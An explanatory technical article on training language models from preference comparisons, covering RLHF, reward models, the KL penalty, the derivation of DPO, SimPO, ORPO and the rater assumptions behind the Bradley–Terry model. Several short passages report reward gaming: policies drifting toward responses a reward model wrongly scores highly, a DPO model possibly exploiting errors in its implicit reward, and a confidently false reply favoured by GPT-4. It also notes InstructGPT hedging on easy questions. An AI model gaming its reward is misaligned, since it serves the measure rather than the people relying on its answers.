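# Preference-based fine-tuning without an explicit reward model: assumptions and data requirements

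## What does it mean to train a language model on comparisons?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements that one response is better than another. Developers first train the model to predict the next word over a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but does not make it reliably do what a user asks. They then collect comparisons of responses from raters, who are people or sometimes other models, and train the model to produce more responses like the ones the raters chose.

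Developers can train a language model on comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a separate reward model that gives any response a numerical score, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF, so the explanation starts with RLHF.

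### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the response and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01.

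For a given prompt, the model defines a probability for every possible response. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of training by trial and reward, call a rule that picks actions in this way a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a language model as a policy. The usual notation is π(y | x), the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x.

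Products of several hundred numbers below one become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the example, the three logs are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and their sum is −4.61, the log of 0.01. This sum is the response's log-probability. A value nearer to zero means a more probable response, and each extra token either lowers the value or leaves it unchanged.

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with the responses they want, then adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probabilities of those responses. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as ordinary language-model training with the loss (the number that training reduces) set to zero on the prompt, so that only the response's tokens count. The method works, but someone has to write every response.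 Each example also shows only one acceptable answer and doesn't show which of the model's other likely answers are bad.

### Why raters compare

People can often judge work that they couldn't produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

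Raters could give marks out of ten instead of comparing responses. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute numbers in early experiments, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. The best direct measurement comes from an older study unrelated to language models, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could compare the two kinds of answer. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and the orderings derived from numbers were wrong 46% of the time. The typical worker took 84 seconds to compare and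 305 to estimate.

Comparing was faster and less error-prone than scoring in all seven tasks, but the difference in error varied a lot. It was small for rating advertising taglines, the task most like judging a model's prose. Taglines have no right answer, so error was measured as disagreement between workers, which was 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. A comparison also yields only one bit, while a mark out of 100 could in principle yield much more, and Shah and colleagues show that comparing is better overall only when its noise is low enough. For text, the main reasons to use comparisons are therefore that they are faster and that they avoid differences in how raters use a scale, such as one rater's 7 being another's 5.

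### From choices to scores

Raters disagree. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the InstructGPT models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A training method therefore has to treat a choice as a chance event whose odds depend on how good the two responses are. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes

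P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

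The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of a score, and developers set it by convention. People may not choose as the formula supposes, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Their reason was that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better option is, which the formula alone does not account for.

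### The steps of RLHF

RLHF usually starts with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers freeze one copy as the reference policy, π_ref, and train another copy, the policy.

To train a language model on comparisons, developers first collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. They sample responses to each prompt from the model, and a rater marks which is better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having raters rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

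The reward model comes next. Developers take a copy of the language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). They train it to minimise, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

This loss is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training therefore changes the parameters most on pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, treats the reward model's output as the log odds that raters will prefer a summary.

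When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in as many as K − 1 pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from each prompt in a single batch element. In a cross-validation test, their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data was used in training and 69.6% of those made by unseen raters. Two raters agreed with each other about as often.

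The last step is reinforcement learning. Developers adjust the policy π to maximise, on average over prompts,

expected reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the policy itself samples the responses y. The first term alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The second term, the KL penalty, charges it for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, takes for each the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, and averages. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy would rarely give.

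The setting β (beta) is the penalty per unit of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A policy that gives the better response 90% of the time raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, so the change is clearly worthwhile. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which cancels nearly all of the 0.4 gain.

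The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. It was trained on responses from earlier models, and its scores are reliable only for similar responses. A policy trained only to maximise reward will drift toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of positive reviews as the reward in one test, and they note that optimising it without a constraint would produce incoherent text. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the goal, because the raters judged only style and staying close to the original model kept the text coherent and on topic.

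The penalty does not prevent every kind of damage. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered performance on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. Raising β greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores. Mixing in some ordinary next-word training worked better.

Training uses reinforcement learning because a response consists of discrete tokens, so gradients of the reward cannot pass back through the sampled text to the model's parameters. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples a response, scores it and subtracts the penalty. It then adjusts the model in small steps, making the response more probable if the result was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected result.

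### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the approach on agents whose tasks did not involve language. Raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and they kept taking new clips from the agent's latest behaviour.

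On eight simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat training on the game's own score, apparently because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so small differences mean little. The backflip is perhaps the most persuasive case, because it is hard to see how anyone would write down a reward for it. People taught a simulated robot to do one backflip after another with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

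"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment that gathered all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a reward model that captured only part of the goal. The agent learned to avoid losing points but did not try to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added the KL penalty. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked the summaries, possibly because they could quickly check accuracy by looking for copied sentences.

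InstructGPT applied the full pipeline to GPT-3 and to the open-ended requests that customers were sending to OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (some 13,000 prompts) and ranked responses for the reward model (33,000 prompts). The reinforcement-learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data showed much the same preferences, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned the particular preferences of the original group.

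Ouyang and colleagues note that the InstructGPT models follow the preferences of a particular set of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who worked from the researchers' instructions. The researchers had told these contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why the models hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

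### What RLHF must hold in memory and sample

The reinforcement-learning stage uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy for computing the penalty, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and reference policy had 175 billion parameters each. The reward model had 6 billion, as did the value function, which started as a copy of it. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights of all four take up about 724 gigabytes. Training needs more memory for the gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters partly to save computation and partly because training it at 175 billion could be unstable.

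The reinforcement-learning objective averages over responses from the current policy, so the training loop has to keep generating new ones, token by token, and scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses for each run. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, the reinforcement-learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.) The larger figure includes the extra next-word training. Both are small compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3 itself.

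RLHF used less than 2% as much compute as the original training. The greater difficulty is running a system with several large networks, a generation loop and many settings to tune, which Rafailov and colleagues call complex and often unstable. DPO keeps the policy and the reference policy, drops the other two networks, and trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without generating samples during training. This is possible because the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy.

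## How does direct preference optimisation do without a reward model?

The exact solution of the RLHF objective links every reward function to its one optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this link to replace the reward model with the policy in the loss that normally trains a reward model. Minimising that loss on preference pairs trains the policy directly.

### The best policy for a given reward

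Both terms of the RLHF objective, the expected reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's own responses. They therefore fit under one average, and the task is to find the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms then merge into one:

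log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The average of this quantity would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total fixes that. The total is the normalising term, or partition function:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, but not on π. The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and no choice of π can change log Z(x). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

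π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled to add up to 1. Reinforcement learning researchers knew this formula well before DPO. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with β set to 1:

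| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log of best policy ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the best policy. That policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the objective. A policy that always gave response C would have a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so it would score only 0.39. The reference policy itself would score 0.7.

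With β at 0.1, the best policy would give response C more than 99.9% of the probability. With β at 10, the probabilities would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, hardly different from the reference policy's.

### Working back from policy to reward

With three possible responses, the formula solves the whole problem, but a real model has far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Even a rough estimate of Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

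DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, log Z is 1.03. Adding it to the last column of the table returns the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. For C and A, the difference is 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, which comes entirely from the probabilities of the two policies. The model then gives a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, that a rater prefers C to A.

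All that remains is to replace the unknown best policy π* with the policy under training, and to choose its parameters so that the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

The direct preference optimisation loss is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The normalising term also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry.

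Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy. The computation takes a few lines of code. Because the reference policy never changes, developers can calculate its log-probabilities once, store them and remove it from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

### The reward model inside the policy

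DPO uses a reward but doesn't train a separate model to compute it. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward throughout training, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the reward that the language model implicitly defines. After training, anyone who has both the policy π and the reference policy π_ref can score a new response by subtracting its log-probability under π_ref from its log-probability under π and multiplying by β.

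Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can express any free-standing reward model, up to differences that have no practical effect. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, such as 10 extra points for every response to one question. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices by raters and lead to the same best policy. Provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that a policy can express as β · log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example, the family of (0, 1, 2) also contains (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97), which is the version a DPO-trained policy would express.

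The proof assumes a policy that can represent any probabilities. It doesn't establish that a real network, trained on a limited set of pairs, will learn the same policy that RLHF would have produced. DPO also keeps RLHF's assumption about raters, since it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn implicit rewards into predicted choices.

### What a training step changes

Training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

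−β · w · ( gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) )

where w = σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

A step therefore raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and low when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

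At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. Every pair then has a loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) and a weight of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen response has gained 1 in log-probability while the rejected one has lost 9. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 and −0.9, a difference of 1, so the loss has fallen to 0.313 and the weight to 0.27. If the chosen response had lost 9 and the rejected one had gained 1, the loss would be 1.313 and the weight 0.73.

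The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also be 0.313 if the chosen response had lost 1 and the rejected response had lost 11.

The setting β controls how quickly a pair's weight in training falls as its two log-probabilities move apart, and this is how DPO keeps the policy near the reference without a penalty term in the loss. In the example, the log-probabilities have moved apart by 10. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, that gap would give a weight of 0.007, leaving the pair with almost no further effect. With β at 0.1, the gap would have to reach 50 before the weight fell that low. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy. In RLHF, reinforcement learning applies the penalty to each newly sampled response, and some developers adjust its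 strength during the run. In DPO, as Lambert points out, the dataset and β fix the final distance in advance.

The weight also prevents the model from collapsing into repetitive text. A simpler method, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones with constant weight. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, the method can keep reducing its loss by making rejected responses ever less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarisation model this way, its response to one Reddit post about a relationship was the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. DPO changes the log-probabilities in the same two directions, and the reference policy affects the update only through the weight.

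### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The experiments are small by current standards, and their results support different conclusions across tasks.

The sentiment task was the most tightly controlled. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The researchers first fine-tuned it on reviews, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, decided which continuation in each pair was more positive. Since the classifier's score was the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method obtained at each level of KL divergence from the reference policy. They ran 22 training runs with different settings and tested each model every 100 steps. DPO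 obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's true score instead of a fitted reward model.

Both methods have the same objective, so this result shows that DPO optimised it better on this task, getting closer to the best achievable trade-off. The result has little bearing on human preferences, because the classifier's labels had none of the random errors or inconsistencies found in human ratings.

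For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that an OpenAI team had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The summaries in those comparisons came from a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 then judged the new summaries against ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures, where token choice is more random, PPO's performance could drop to that of the base GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant improvement. The researchers had barely tuned β, so DPO may be able to perform better than these results show.

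Because the win rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, the researchers compared it with human judgement. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 67% of these judgements when its instructions asked for concise summaries, and the humans agreed with one another on 65%. With simpler instructions, GPT-4 chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the dataset's summaries and PPO won 26%. PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons, which DPO cannot use, so there was some reason to expect PPO to generalise better.

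The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic in which people had marked the better of two final replies. No suitable reference policy existed, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the chosen replies. DPO then produced replies that GPT-4 rated above the dataset's own chosen replies, and no other computationally efficient method did. But the researchers had no comparable PPO model. They tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 replies from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better.

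One published example is a reason for caution about the dialogue scores. Asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were then the dominant racial group in the United States. GPT-4 preferred this reply to the dataset's more modest one because it was more detailed. Rafailov and colleagues also found that performance on the dialogue task fell slightly late in training, and wondered whether the model had begun to exploit errors in its implicit reward.

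According to Lambert, developers did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn 2023. They then used it to train many open models, and researchers began to publish variants. Several of these also remove the reference policy.

### SimPO: scoring by average log-probability

If the reference policy affects the update only through a weight, perhaps something simpler could supply that weight. Two methods from around the same time as DPO, both described by Liu and colleagues, compare chosen and rejected responses using only the policy's log-probabilities. SLiC-HF uses the total log-probability of each response, and RRHF uses the average per token.

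Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took up the average. Their method, simple preference optimisation, defines the reward of a response as β times its average log-probability per token. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected) − γ )

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the responses in tokens, and γ (gamma) is a margin by which the chosen response should win.

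The average matters because total log-probabilities favour short responses. A chosen response of 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 totals −16, while a rejected response of 10 tokens averaging −1.0 totals −10. The chosen response therefore scores lower on the total, although its tokens are more probable on average. Training on totals would have to inflate the probability of long responses to correct this. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text and its win rate on one benchmark dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%.

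With β at 2 and γ at 1, the same pair gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, a loss of 1.04 and a weight of 0.65. Without the margin, the weight would be 0.40. The margin therefore makes the model learn more from pairs it already ranks correctly. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its responses rose and then fell.

Meng and colleagues wanted to save memory and to remove a mismatch between training and generation. DPO trains on the ratio of two models' probabilities, but the finished model generates responses using only its own. They found that in almost half of the training pairs where a DPO model's implicit reward favoured the chosen response, the model still gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability. They suspected that this mismatch hurts performance.

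The mismatch results partly from the RLHF objective itself. In the three-response example with β at 10, the best policy gives C the highest implicit reward but still produces A most often, because the reference policy gave A a much higher probability than the other responses and the penalty for moving away from that policy is high. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts the reference policy.

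Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "base" setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on example conversations and then trained it on an existing preference dataset. In the "instruct" setting, they started from the developers' chat models, sampled five responses to each prompt and used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst. The table gives two of their measures. AlpacaEval 2 is the percentage of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo rated the model's response above its own, after a correction for length. GSM8K is accuracy on school mathematics problems.

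| Starting model | Measure | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| | GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| | GSM8K | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| | GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |
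| | GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, by 4 to 6 points. Some of that lead may come from tuning. The researchers searched over learning rates for every method, but they also tried twelve combinations of SimPO's two extra hyperparameters and only three values of DPO's β. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the methods were nearly indistinguishable. SimPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, in every setting, by as much as 18 points, so it is risky to rely on chat benchmarks alone.

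SimPO's savings were modest: it took about 20% less time than an ordinary implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory on each processor. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can use as little memory if developers run the reference policy separately. The 10% memory saving is far below Lambert's estimate of half, presumably because the proportion saved depends on how much memory the gradients and optimiser use.

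### ORPO: one stage of training

SimPO still needs a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) set out to merge that stage with preference training. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model only on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose as well. Both kinds of response are plausible replies in the same conversations, and the ordinary supervised loss has no term that penalises the rejected ones.

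Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a penalty for this to the supervised loss:

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] )

Here P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, so it represents a typical probability for a single token. The odds are P / (1 − P), and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The averaging is essential because the probability of a whole response is so close to zero that 1 − P would be practically 1, and the odds would be practically equal to the probability.

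Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0. P is then 0.45 for the chosen response and 0.37 for the rejected one, and the odds are 0.82 and 0.58. The ratio of the odds is 1.40, which makes the penalty 0.54 before weighting. With λ at 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the full loss is 0.80 + 0.05, nearly all of it from ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

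ORPO uses odds rather than plain probabilities because odds widen the gap between the two responses. In this example, the log of the ratio is 0.34 for the odds and 0.20 for the probabilities. Training can therefore lower the penalty without suppressing the rejected response as severely, which matters when a model is still learning what a reply should look like. ORPO needs only two passes through a model for each pair, while DPO without stored values needs four.

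Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on a single preference dataset and scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr β, a Mistral model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on the same dataset, scored 11.0%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but ORPO needed only one training stage. Their other comparisons favour ORPO by more but are less reliable. When they trained Llama 2 with DPO themselves, its output was too poor to evaluate, which suggests a problem with their DPO runs. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings they tested, even though they started ORPO from a fine-tuned model.

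### What goes missing with the reference policy

DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective, and the derivation shows that training aims at the reference policy reweighted by reward. The losses of SimPO and ORPO don't follow from that objective, so they aren't tied to that policy.

Dropping the reference policy from DPO is the same as using one that gives all responses equal probability, because its two terms in the loss would then cancel, leaving only the policy's own log-probabilities. In the three-response example, the best policy would depend only on the rewards, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With real text, such a reference policy would give a string of random characters the same probability as a fluent sentence. SimPO adds length averaging and a margin, so the equivalence isn't exact for it, but its loss likewise doesn't include the probabilities the model assigned before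 training. The model retains its knowledge of which text is plausible only because training starts from a good model and doesn't change it very much.

Dropping the reference policy also removes what *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as an anchor against exploiting errors in the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model without a reference policy has more freedom to collapse or drift, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

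Meng and colleagues concede that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. However, they measured the divergence on chosen responses from a held-out set, and a model could stay close to its starting point on those while drifting in the responses it generates itself.

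ORPO instead constrains the policy through its supervised term, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a form of regularisation. This term ties the policy to the chosen responses in the dataset, whereas DPO ties it to the model's earlier behaviour. Meng and colleagues think the term is the main reason ORPO's mathematics scores largely did not fall. ORPO may reduce variety, however. When Hong and colleagues sampled several responses to the same prompt, the responses from ORPO models were more alike than those from DPO models.

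The benefit of keeping the policy close to a reference model depends on how good that model is. In the Mistral base setting, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score even though the policy moved further from its starting point. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference policy brings little benefit.

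## What must be true of the raters?

Standard reward models and DPO both assume that raters choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe RLHF as depending on two approximations: that scores for individual responses can replace comparisons between them, and that a reward model fitted to old responses stays accurate on the new ones the policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first.

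For the formula to hold, each response to a prompt must have a single score, so that preferences never run in a circle. The chance of choosing the better response must follow the logistic curve. Each judgement must be independent of the others, and it must not matter which rater made it. These assumptions can fail separately, and the consequences differ a good deal.

### Scores and cycles

Suppose three equal groups of raters order responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first group ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own preferences are consistent.

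Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. In DPO, equal scores mean equal log-ratios, so the ideal policy keeps the three responses in the same proportions as the reference policy, despite the two-to-one preferences.

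*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a set of preferences. The test adds the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If no preference is completely certain, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when this sum is zero for every three responses. In the example, each log-odds is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so the sum is 2.08.

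The Bradley-Terry model requires more than preferences without cycles. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score difference is 1, and the model requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 80% do, the majorities still rank the responses consistently as A, B, C, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

Making the model bigger does not help. Wills and colleagues' bound on the loss that DPO can achieve has two terms. One covers networks too small to represent the best scores, and shrinks as the network grows. The other depends only on how far the sums are from zero. In the three-group example, a predictor that could give each pair its own probability would have an average loss of 0.637, while equal scores give 0.693. This small difference in loss corresponds to a drop from 67% to 50% in the share of choices predicted correctly.

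Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons, as when accuracy settles one pair and clarity another. How often this happens with real responses is an empirical question, but the bound implies that slight violations do little harm.

### Labels flipped at random

The logistic curve is partly a convention. An older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, uses the normal distribution instead. With suitable scaling, the two curves are almost the same for pairs with similar scores: a score difference of 1 gives 73% under the logistic curve and 72% under the normal one. At a difference of 4, they give 98.2% and 99.1%, a gap too small to detect in most datasets.

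Errors unrelated to the score difference, such as clicking the wrong button, matter more. The formula leaves them out, so Christiano and colleagues added a fixed share of random answers to it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models such errors as flips, where the dataset records the opposite of the rater's real preference with probability ε.

Take a true score difference of 2, at which 88% of raters prefer the better response. If 20% of the labels flip, the share choosing it in the data is

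0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

and 0.73 corresponds to a score difference of only 0.99. A true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.57 and a difference of 4 to 1.32. No difference can exceed 1.39, the log-odds of 80 to 20.
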